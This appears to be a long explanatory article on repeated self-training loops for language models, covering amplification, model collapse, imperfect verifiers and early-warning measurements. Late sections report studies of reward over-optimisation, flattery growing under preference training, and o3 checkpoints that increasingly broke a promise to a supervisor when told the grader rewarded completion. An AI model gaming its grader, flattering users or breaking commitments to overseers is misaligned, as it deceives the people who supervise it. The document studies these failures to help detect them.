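Easy problems yield plenty of correct solutions, but the student already writes solutions like them. Singh and colleagues kept at most ten solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the data. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a version of the loop with many very short rounds, easy problems can stop contributing entirely. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem, so a problem provides no training signal if its answers are all right or all wrong. The last column of the table gives the chance that a problem gets both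 right and wrong answers and therefore provides a signal.

Progress therefore depends on whether training on the problems in the middle makes harder ones solvable. If it doesn't, the loop runs out of those problems and converges. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the large model found a correct solution to about 5,000 of the 7,500 training problems, so it learned nothing from the other third. A smaller model learned more from the large model's solutions than from its own, probably because the large model had solved more of the problems.

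More varied samples can include rare solutions, but they also include more answers that are correct only by luck. In *STaR*, more random sampling produced more correct answers with wrong reasoning, and the models trained on them did worse. On addition, the written steps gradually became nonsense and the model stopped improving.

### What improved over four rounds of rStar-Math

In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced plain sampling with the kind of tree search used in board games. They collected 747,000 mathematics problems with known answers. The model wrote each solution one step at a time, with Python code for every step, and the search dropped steps whose code failed to run. Steps that often led to the right answer earned high scores. The student then trained on the two highest-scoring correct solutions to each problem.

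A second model, the process judge, learned to tell high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones. From the third round on, it helped guide the search that produced the training data. It also guided the search on test problems, where the program had no answer key.

| Round | Training problems the search solved | Olympiad-level training problems it solved | New student alone, MATH | First student with new judge, MATH | New student with new judge, MATH |
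|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.2% | 21.0% | 69.6% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 66.6% | 56.0% | 73.6% | 84.1% | 86.6% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 62.2% | 75.8% | 85.2% | 87.0% |
| 4 | 90.3% | 80.6% | 78.4% | 87.0% | 89.4% |

The student started at 58.8%. Its largest gain, 10.8 points, came in the first round, which was ordinary distillation from solutions written by a different model with 236 billion weights. The three rounds in which the 7-billion-weight student helped to teach itself added 4.0, 2.2 and 2.6 points.

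Search with the judge added 5.6 points to the first student's score and 13.0, 11.2 and 11.0 to the later ones. The gain from amplification stayed large as the student improved, mainly because the judge improved too. Replacing the first judge with the fourth, while keeping the first student, raised the score by 11.8 points, and then replacing the first student with the fourth added only 2.4. Most of the combined system's progress came from better selection, and at the end the student alone still scored 11 points lower than the combined system.

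The first two columns show the loop solving steadily more problems, but the amount of search grew as well. The first round used eight attempts per problem and the second used 16. In the fourth round, Guan and colleagues gave unsolved problems another 64 attempts, and up to 128 if those failed. Some of the rise from 62% to 81% on Olympiad-level problems must come from this extra search, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

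They stopped after checking 20 of the remaining unsolved problems by hand and finding that the answer key was wrong for 19 of them. The loop had nearly run out of valid problems, although the student could still have learned more from the solutions it had. Accuracy also depended on which correct solutions they trained on. Training on two random correct solutions per problem gave 72.4% on MATH, six points less than training on the two that the search rated highest.

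### Formal proofs

A proof checker such as Lean tests every step, unlike an answer key, so a proof that passes does prove the formal statement, though that statement may still be a poor translation of the intended problem. This makes theorem proving a natural setting for the loop. *STaR* describes an early version from 2022 that started from a model already trained on a lot of mathematics, sampled many proofs per theorem, and trained a separate model to estimate how promising each position was.

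AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, combined Lean with search and reinforcement learning modelled on AlphaZero. It proved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean. When a problem was too hard, AlphaProof generated many variants of it and trained on those before trying again. Some variants were easier, so AlphaProof could find proofs to learn from even when it had none for the original problem.

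Goedel-Prover (2025) followed the basic recipe more closely. Each prover attempted a large collection of formal statements, Lean checked the proofs, and the valid ones were added to the next prover's training data. Goedel-Prover-V2 added artificial problems of increasing difficulty and trained the model to repair failed proofs using Lean's error messages. It also averaged the weights of models from different stages of training, because the proofs became less varied as training went on. The larger version proved 88% of miniF2F, a set of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each.

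A perfect verifier doesn't help when the model finds no proofs. *Iterative Retry* also reports results for its method on Lean, where retries almost never succeeded and one round of training lowered the model's score by 2.4 points.

### Does training widen coverage or narrow it?

A model's score can rise because it solves the same problems more reliably, even if it can't solve any new ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models' coverage before and after reinforcement learning. Coverage is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among k samples. The trained models had higher coverage with one sample, but with tens or hundreds of samples the original models caught up and overtook them on mathematics, programming and visual problems.

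One run trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems. The last two columns give the model's results on 821 similar problems that it never trained on.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
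| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The amplified student is the student given 256 attempts at each problem and a verifier to pick out a correct answer. On the training problems, the student's score rose by 33 points while the amplified student's fell by three, so the gain from amplification shrank from 57 points to 22. On the new problems, the student had almost stopped improving with one attempt by step 450, and with 256 attempts it solved about 43 fewer problems than before training.

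Coverage can fall like this because rare successes barely affect a single-attempt score. If training lowers a problem's success rate from 1% to 0.1%, the average single-attempt score hardly changes, but the chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts drops from 92% to 23%. On another mathematics test, Yue and colleagues found that training increased both the number of problems the model almost always solved and the number it never solved.

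On AIME 2024, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a batch of programming problems, a trained model failed on four that the original could solve and solved one that the original couldn't. Sampling more randomly from the trained model recovered only part of the lost coverage, so loss of variety doesn't explain the whole difference.

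A weak model may guess the right number when given hundreds of attempts, so Yue and colleagues read every solution with a correct answer to the hardest solvable GSM8K problems. The original model had sound reasoning at least once on 24 of the 25 problems, and the trained model on 23. Programming problems are hard to solve by luck because a program has to pass every test.

Other results suggest that training can extend what a model can solve. Singh and colleagues' model had better coverage than the original at every number of samples they tried, although its lead was usually largest with one sample. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), three trained models with 7 to 9 billion weights kept a clear lead over their original versions as the number of samples increased, while a smaller model's lead narrowed. That comparison stopped at 16 samples, however, and the original models in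 Yue and colleagues' tests often needed many more to catch up.

*ProRL* (2025) makes the strongest case that this training can add new abilities. Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original failed no matter how many attempts it had. Coverage tended to grow most where the original was weak, and it fell on some mathematics tests where the original was already strong.

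*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a related report on prolonged training of the same model, also found uneven gains in ordinary scores, 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Both projects started from a model that had already learned from a much stronger one. A common safeguard penalizes a model for moving away from its original version, but both projects periodically replaced the original with the latest version for this comparison. In Yue and colleagues' tests, a fixed penalty left the single-attempt score about the same but lowered coverage considerably.

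Later experiments partly support both sides. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and found that the untrained model could solve all of them within 64 samples. But when training continued for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, not counting improvements in answer format.

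*Select and Improve* (2026) controlled what models knew before reinforcement learning. Some first learned to reason only forwards through artificial problems of two to five steps, some only backwards, and some both ways. Reinforcement learning extended these skills to problems of six to nine steps, but no model taught only one strategy invented the other. Accuracy levelled off at about 60% for models that knew only forward reasoning and 50% for those that knew only backward reasoning. Models that knew both did better because reinforcement learning taught them which to use.

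These findings conflict less than they seem to, because "solvable" depends on the number of attempts. If the original model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, a test with 1,024 samples will almost always count it as unsolvable. If training raises the rate to one in ten, the problem looks newly solvable, even though the original model could have written the solution. The gain is still real, because the model can now learn from that problem in the next round.

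When a model has already seen plenty of one kind of problem, short training on it seems mostly to improve reliability and can narrow coverage. The evidence for wider coverage comes mainly from long training on tasks where the starting model was weak. Yue and colleagues did not test very long training or tasks with many rounds of feedback, and they named both as possible ways past the limit.

A stronger teacher can also extend what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a small model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, had better coverage than the original small model at every number of samples. That gain runs out too if the teacher stays the same. In *UNDO* (Jain, Goyal and Shridhar, 2025), a fixed model with 70 billion weights rewrote its explanations in each round to address a small student's mistakes. One student's score on GSM8K rose from 51.0%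 to 53.2% and then 55.0%, but fell to 53.6% in the fourth round.

### Harder problems in every round

If problems stop being useful once the model has mastered them, the loop needs a supply of slightly harder ones. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* with a tiny model of 14 million weights. The model first trained on correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits, written last digit first to make carrying easier. In each round, it answered 50,000 sums one digit longer than before, then trained on those answers and all the earlier data. No one checked the answers, but the model ended up adding 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

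The method works because a model that has learned n-digit sums can often do sums of n + 1 digits. On a fixed test of 20-digit sums, the score would have reached its maximum after a few rounds and stayed there, while the range of sums the model could do kept growing for dozens more rounds. In Yue and colleagues' run, the score on a fixed test rose while the range of problems the model could solve shrank.

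The growth could also speed up. As training went on, the model could handle sums further beyond the longest it had trained on, so Lee and colleagues let each round add every length the model already answered with over 99% accuracy. If a model can always reach 10% beyond its current length, the length compounds, doubling about every seven rounds. On multiplication, a faster schedule of this kind reached ten-digit numbers in 19 rounds instead of 41. But Lee and colleagues used correct answers to decide how far each round could safely go. A developer working on unsolved problems wouldn't have those answers and would have to estimate the safe distance.

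Harder tasks required filtering the model's answers. With numbers written in the usual digit order, accuracy on addition collapsed after a few rounds. Most wrong answers were too short, so Lee and colleagues discarded answers much shorter than the longest in the same batch. The model then stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits.

For multiplication, training started with five-digit numbers and written-out working. After seven unfiltered rounds, the model got only 13.7% of six-digit multiplications right. Lee and colleagues then trained five models separately and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. On products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. With voting and the length filter, the models reached nine-digit multiplication by round 31. Independence mattered here too, since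 models that all trained on the same self-generated data did worse.

In mazes, the models started with shortest paths of up to nine moves and reached 30 with voting. Lee and colleagues also tried an external verifier, a program that checked whether each move was legal and whether the path ended in the right place. It worked about as well as voting, but checking only the endpoint worked less well.

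### How much label error the process survives

Errors in one round's answers make the next round's answers worse, because the model learns longer sums from its own answers to shorter ones. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. In most of their runs, the model was less accurate on the next length than the data it had just trained on. If the error rate grew by half each round, for example, a 1% error rate would reach 58% after ten rounds.

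In one experiment, ten models that had learned sums of up to ten digits were trained on different amounts of their own answers. Training on more answers made models worse if their accuracy on 11-digit sums was below 98%, but the amount made no clear difference for models above 98%. An error rate of a few per cent in the first round of self-training could therefore harm the model in this experiment.

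Models that had been through more rounds tolerated more errors. Lee and colleagues deliberately corrupted answers in the fifth and 20th rounds, then continued for five more rounds. In both cases, the model coped with errors up to a threshold and failed beyond it, and the threshold was higher in the 20th round. The type of error also mattered, as it did in training on majority votes. Dropped digits and off-by-one digits, which resemble the model's own mistakes, did more harm than random numbers of the right length.

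Repeated training didn't correct the mistakes already in the data. The model's accuracy on 19-digit sums it had answered wrongly fell further as the rounds went on, because it was memorising its wrong answers. It could still solve longer sums, apparently by treating the wrong answers as exceptions.

### Models that set their own problems

Lee and colleagues could make addition problems harder by lengthening the numbers by a digit. Most subjects have no equally simple way to adjust difficulty, so some systems train a model to write its own problems as well as solve them.

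*Absolute Zero* (2025) does this with short programs. The model proposes a program, hides the input, the output or the program itself, and then tries to work out the hidden part. Running the code shows whether the answer is right. Proposing a task brings no reward if the model always or never solves it, and otherwise harder tasks bring more reward. This keeps the problems in the useful middle of the table above. The proposed programs became more complex and varied during training, and larger models gained more than smaller ones.

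*R-Zero* (2025) uses mathematics questions instead. One copy of a model writes them and is rewarded most when a second copy's answers split about evenly. The second copy then trains on those questions. After three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model had improved by an average of 6.5 points on a set of mathematics tests. But *R-Zero* has no program to check the answers, so it labels each question by majority vote. As the questions got harder, the share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

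## What makes repeated rounds degrade a model?

In *R-Zero*, the labels got worse with each round because the questions got harder. Repeated rounds can also degrade a model when the questions stay the same. The simplest reason is that each round trains the new model on a limited sample of the previous model's output, so the new model loses anything the sample misses.

### Copying from a finite sample

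Suppose a model is just a normal distribution, or bell curve. In each round it generates 100 numbers, and training fits a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, which picks the curve that makes those numbers most probable. On average, this method underestimates the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) because it measures distances from the sample's own mean, which fits the sample better than the true mean does. With 100 numbers, the estimate averages 99/100 of the true value, so the expected variance falls by 1% per round. After 100 rounds it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

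A typical run loses more variance than this average. The estimate also varies randomly by about 14% per round, and equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel out, so a 14% rise followed by a 14% fall leaves 98% of the starting value. In a typical run, this removes roughly another 1% of the variance per round, leaving about 13% after 100 rounds. A few runs that keep much more variance pull the average up to 37%.

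Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) named this process "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They proved that if the sample size stays the same, the variance eventually shrinks to zero even when each round corrects the 1% bias.

The same thing happens to a model that chooses between separate answers. Suppose it answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer, and each round trains it to reproduce the exact proportions in 100 of its own samples. The proportions drift at random until one answer is missing from the 100 samples, and the model never gives that answer again. It has a 60% chance of ending up always right and a 40% chance of ending up always wrong. Across many such questions, average accuracy stays close to 60%. At first, ten samples per question almost always include a right answer,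 but eventually they do so for only about 60% of the questions.

Rare answers disappear first. An answer with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 samples.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia text, training each new model on passages written by the one before. Later models became worse at predicting real articles when the researchers kept none of the original text, but only slightly worse when they mixed in a random 10% of it each round. The models wrote using beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling, and this probably sped up the loss of variety. Later models wrote more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have written, so errors were building up while variety shrank.

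### Keeping the earlier data

Most early experiments discarded the old data in every round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer et al., 2024) compares this with keeping all the data, using a linear model that fits noisy data and then generates equally noisy data for its successor. If new data replace the old, each round adds a fresh fitting error, so the expected squared error after n rounds is n times that of the first round. If the data accumulate, round i supplies only 1/i of the total and shifts the fit by 1/i as much. It therefore adds 1/i² as much squared error as the first round. Since the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, the expected squared error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first round.

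| Rounds | Error if new data replace old | Error if a growing amount of new data replaces old | Error if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

In the third column, each round generates as much data as the accumulating loop would have by then, but all of it comes from the latest model. The error grows more slowly but still without limit, so the benefit of accumulation doesn't come from the amount of data alone.

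Small language models trained on simple children's stories showed the same pattern. Their prediction error rose from round to round when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated pictures of faces. Its error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies the bell curve under accumulation. If the first round has 100 real samples and all data stay in the pool, the expected variance never falls below 98% of its true value, compared with 37% after 100 rounds of replacement. The paper also considers adding fresh real data to each new batch, not labelled as real. Any fixed share of real data, however small, eventually brings the estimates to the true values. The share can even shrink over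 time, but the estimates reach the true values only if each round's fresh real data, taken as a fraction of the whole pool and summed over all rounds, grows without limit.

Convergence slows once more than half of each batch is model-generated, and it becomes arbitrarily slow as that share approaches 100%.

Other results are less reassuring. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) points out that researchers define "collapse" differently, which accounts for part of the disagreement. For Gerstgrasser and colleagues, a loop avoids collapse if its error stays below some limit, whereas that paper compares the error with what the same amount of natural data would have achieved. The accumulating linear model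 avoids collapse under the first definition, because its error never exceeds 1.64 times the first round's, but not under the second, because 100 times as much real data would have cut the error to about a hundredth.

An amplify-then-distill loop has to improve the model, not just keep it from getting worse. Keeping data from earlier rounds preserves variety, but it also keeps the answers of weaker students. After ten rounds that each add the same amount of data, the newest and best answers make up only a tenth of the training data.

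### Filtering with an imperfect verifier

All these models learned from their own output without selecting from it, so at best they could stay as good as they were. Selection can make the training data better than the model's typical output, but *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a finding that biased selection speeds up collapse.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good the verifier has to be in a simple case. A model labels examples with one of two labels and gets a share p of them wrong. The verifier keeps a right label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. A new model then trains on an unlimited number of the labels that remain. It learns the correct rule if p is below

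p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

and learns the exact opposite if p is above it. At the threshold, equal numbers of right and wrong labels get through.

Suppose the verifier keeps 80% of right labels and 40% of wrong ones, so p* is two thirds. If 60 of 100 labels are wrong, 32 right and 24 wrong labels pass, and the new model learns the correct rule. If 70 are wrong, 24 right and 28 wrong labels pass, and the model learns the opposite rule. Without a filter, the threshold is 50%. Real training has limited data and more than two possible answers, so the switch would be less abrupt. The theorem also assumes that the verifier judges every example independently, but real verifiers tend to make the same mistake on similar examples.

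Feng and colleagues then trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. Its single best guess was accurate to within 1% for 20.2% of matrices. The model often produced accurate answers that it couldn't identify. Among 50 candidate answers, at least one was within 1% for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate the model rated most probable was that accurate for only 19.2%.

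In this task and in summarising news, training on unfiltered output produced models worse than the one that generated the data, even with more data, while training on imperfectly filtered output produced better ones. A stronger model wasn't always a better filter. Llama 3 was worse than Llama 2 at selecting Llama 2's summaries.

### When the teacher gets worse

In some loops, the teacher is the same model as the student but has extra information. The teacher's advantage then depends on how well the model uses that information, and training the student can damage this ability.

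*ReSAIL* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports this in agents that do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The agent attempted a set of tasks and wrote a short summary of each attempt, with advice on what to do and what to avoid. A frozen copy of the model, given the summary, served as the teacher, and the student learned to match its predictions without seeing the summary. The trained student then made new attempts and became the next teacher.

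With the OEL method, an 8-billion-weight model improved from 57.0% to 66.7% on unfamiliar tasks in the first round. It then fell to 61.7% in the second round and 41.4% in the third, well below where it had started. The method from *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* had worked well for a single round on software tasks, but it also degraded the model when Jin and colleagues adapted it for repeated rounds. A 4-billion-weight model trained that way rose from 39.6% to 43.2%, then fell to 31.5% and 18.2%.

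The repair has three parts. The first, selection, trains only on the 5% of steps where reading the summary changes the teacher's predictions most. The second, balancing, gives each attempt equal weight, however many of its steps are selected. The third, retention, also shows the student the summary and penalises it for predicting differently from the frozen teacher. Retention matters because the same weights have to serve as both student and teacher. Ordinary training improves the student when it doesn't see the summary, but does nothing to preserve what the model does with the summary.

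With all three parts, the 8-billion-weight model reached 78.4% after three rounds. Tests of the parts on the 4-billion-weight model show what each one adds:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OEL alone | 47.1% | 46.1% | 38.5% |
| Selection | 61.5% | 56.5% | 37.8% |
| Balancing | 51.3% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Retention | 49.0% | 49.7% | 53.9% |
| Selection and balancing | 60.4% | 58.9% | 45.6% |
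| All three | 57.3% | 63.5% | 67.2% |

Selection alone performed best after one round but worst after three, so a developer who compared the methods over a single round would have chosen it.

Jin and colleagues measured the teacher directly by giving each version of the 4-billion-weight model the same fixed summaries. With selection and balancing but no retention, success with a summary fell from 61.5% after the first round to 52.6% after the second and 44.8% after the third. By the second round, the summary lowered the model's score by about six points, so the amplification gain had become negative. With retention, success rose over the same rounds from 58.9% to 69.8% and then 70.3%.

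The teacher's decay is probably not the whole explanation. Jin and colleagues also tried a penalty that kept the student close to the frozen teacher only when neither saw a summary. It raised the third-round score to 65.9%, almost as high as full retention did, so limiting how far the model moved in each round accounted for much of the benefit. But this version scored only 62.2% with a summary, so the summary was again lowering the score. Three rounds are too few to show how this would have affected later rounds. Each version was also trained only once, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

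### Traits that fade, persist or grow

Repeated training might also strengthen a model's habits, such as flattering its users. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and contempt for people, in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. ("Idempotent" describes an operation that changes nothing when repeated.) They first trained a model to show a trait. Then, in each round, they restarted from the original model and trained it on text written by the previous round's model. Another model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100. They counted a run as amplification if the score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the first trained model's.

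The traits mostly persisted or faded. When the models trained on free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait. Amplification was also rare, and hard to reproduce, when they trained on answers to users' questions. Superstitious optimism grew in a run with 24 initial examples, but with 26 it faded almost to nothing by the sixth round. It did not grow in any of ten repeats of the 24-example run with different random choices.

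In Roe and colleagues' examples, amplification appeared with only 30 or 40 new training texts per round and usually disappeared with more. This fits the way chance can push a model far in either direction when samples are small. With 250 or 1,000 texts per round, one trait stayed at about the same strength throughout.

Preference training gave a different result. It makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative to the other. Roe and colleagues always marked the latest model's answer as preferred over the original model's, to imitate users who like each new version better. When each round continued from the previous round's weights, traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme. When each round restarted from the original model, amplification mostly stopped. The one exception combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate, and there the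 trait stopped growing after the second round.

Imitation trains a model to match the previous one, so once the copy is perfect, further imitation doesn't change it. Preference training rewards whatever separates the new model from the original. Suppose a trait starts at 20 points and each round of preference training adds 10. If the weights carry forward, the trait reaches 50 after three rounds. If every round starts again from the original model, the increases don't accumulate, and each round ends at 30.

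Carrying weights forward therefore isn't harmful in itself, but it lets both improvements and faults accumulate from round to round. AlphaGo Zero kept training the same network and became stronger because the results of real games corrected it, whereas the experiment with traits had no such correction.

These results come from small datasets, with 12 test questions per trait. Users' preferences are also less consistent than a rule that always favours the newest model. Flattery could still plausibly grow this way, because many users prefer answers that agree with them.

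### Training against a flawed verifier

Selection favours answers that score well, including those that do so by mistake. Suppose a verifier's score is an answer's true quality plus an unrelated error, and the two vary equally. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 100 answers, that answer's score will be about 3.5 standard deviations of quality above average, but half of that margin will be error.

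Unrelated errors mostly cancel out in training, as they do in majority votes, but a verifier that gives extra points to long answers does so every time. The student learns to write longer answers, and the verifier rewards length again in the next round.

The result is usually called over-optimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes its typical course. A reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and a language model then trains to get high scores from it. The scores keep rising, but people's true preference for the answers rises only at first and then often falls.

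*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether updating the verifier in every round solves the problem. To measure true quality cheaply, the study used a large reward model with 7 billion weights in place of people. In each of four rounds, the student wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the large model chose the better answer in each pair. A much smaller reward model learned from these choices, and the student was then trained to score highly on it. Each round needs new choices because training changes the student's answers until they no longer resemble the ones the reward model learned to judge.

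Over-optimisation decreased from round to round as the small reward models came closer to the large one. But the gains shrank after three rounds for most methods, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method. Pooling the choices from all rounds worked far better than the other ways of using them. A verifier trained only on the latest answers may stop penalising old faults, just as Go programs that learned to resist one version of an attack still lost to other versions.

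Restarting the student from its original weights each round was again the safe option, although it limited how far the student could be optimised. Students that began from the previous round's weights, or from a mixture of old and new weights, often failed to recover from over-optimisation in an early round.

Besides learning a single flaw, a student can learn the more general strategy of working out what the verifier rewards and providing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Ordinary tests can't detect this strategy because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that tries to please its grader behaves just like one that does what its developers intend.

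Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool on a coding task, which they could finish only by breaking the promise.

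| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader wanted honesty. A developer who tested it only under that condition would have concluded that training had made it more trustworthy.

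Højmark and colleagues also ran the test on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, though the trend was clear in some sets and uncertain in others. Its choices changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. They checked other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and found that none accounted for the result.

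### Losses behind a rising score

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) looked for losses that ordinary test scores don't show. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion weights for several rounds on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions, using answer keys to sort the models' own solutions. Accuracy on the first attempt generally rose, then levelled off or slipped after four or five rounds. On GSM8K, for instance, Mistral-7B went from 61.8% to between 68.9% and 72.8%, depending on the training method.

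They then collected the problems that a later Mistral model solved on its first attempt but the first-round model didn't. When the first-round model had up to 64 attempts at each, it solved nearly all of them. As in the tests by Yue and colleagues, training had mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, though lucky guesses may have helped the first-round model on multiple-choice questions.

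Variety fell in every method and on all three measures, which covered different word sequences, differences in meaning and, for mathematics, different equations. It fell among correct solutions as well as wrong ones. This doesn't hurt a user who needs one right answer, but it leaves fewer unusual solutions for the next round to select from.

Wu, Li and Liu also tested the models trained on GSM8K on algebra problems at five levels of difficulty. Two of the three methods lowered accuracy. The third, preference training, raised accuracy but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest levels. They conclude that the gains on easier problems came with losses on harder ones. Their measure doesn't quite prove this, because it divides the gap by accuracy on the easiest level. If accuracy rose from 50% to 60% on the easiest problems and from 10% to 11% on the hardest, the measure would get worse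 even though the model improved on both.

### Measurements that give early warning

Each cause of degradation affects some other measurement before, or more clearly than, the average score:

| Cause | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of variety | Coverage with many samples, and the number of different correct solutions | Either falls while first-attempt accuracy rises |
| Decay of the teacher | Scores with and without help, using the same tasks and the same help every round | The help adds less, or lowers the score |
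| Growth of a trait | Strength of the trait compared with the original model | A steady rise over several rounds |
| Over-optimisation | An independent judgement of a sample of answers | The verifier's score rises and the independent one doesn't |
| Grader-seeking | Behaviour of two copies trained on opposite claims about the grader | The difference between them grows |
| Narrow generalisation | Accuracy at each level of difficulty on tasks outside the training set | The hardest levels stall or fall |

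With the household agents, such a warning came one round before the student's own score fell sharply. In the second round of the version without retention, the student's score with the fixed summaries fell by nine points, while its own score fell by only 1.5, which could easily have been noise. The student's own score then fell by 13 points in the third round.

Slow changes are easy to miss if a developer compares each model only with the one before. A trait that grows by three points per round looks like noise every time, but after five rounds it has grown by 15 points. The developer should therefore compare each model with the original.

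No single measurement detects every cause of degradation. In Roe and colleagues' preference-training runs, the models' word choices at first became less predictable as the trait grew, so a test of variety alone would not have shown a problem. Coherence scores also stayed fairly high. Sentence length was a simpler sign, and it had collapsed by the fourth round in the example they examined. In training on majority votes, by contrast, the model's answers become more alike as its reward rises.

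A measurement also stops being independent once developers use it to choose which students or answers to keep. If they discard every student whose coverage falls, the loop selects for high scores on that coverage test, and the test becomes another verifier with its own flaws. At least one set of problems and one independent judge should therefore have no influence on training or on the choice of the next student.
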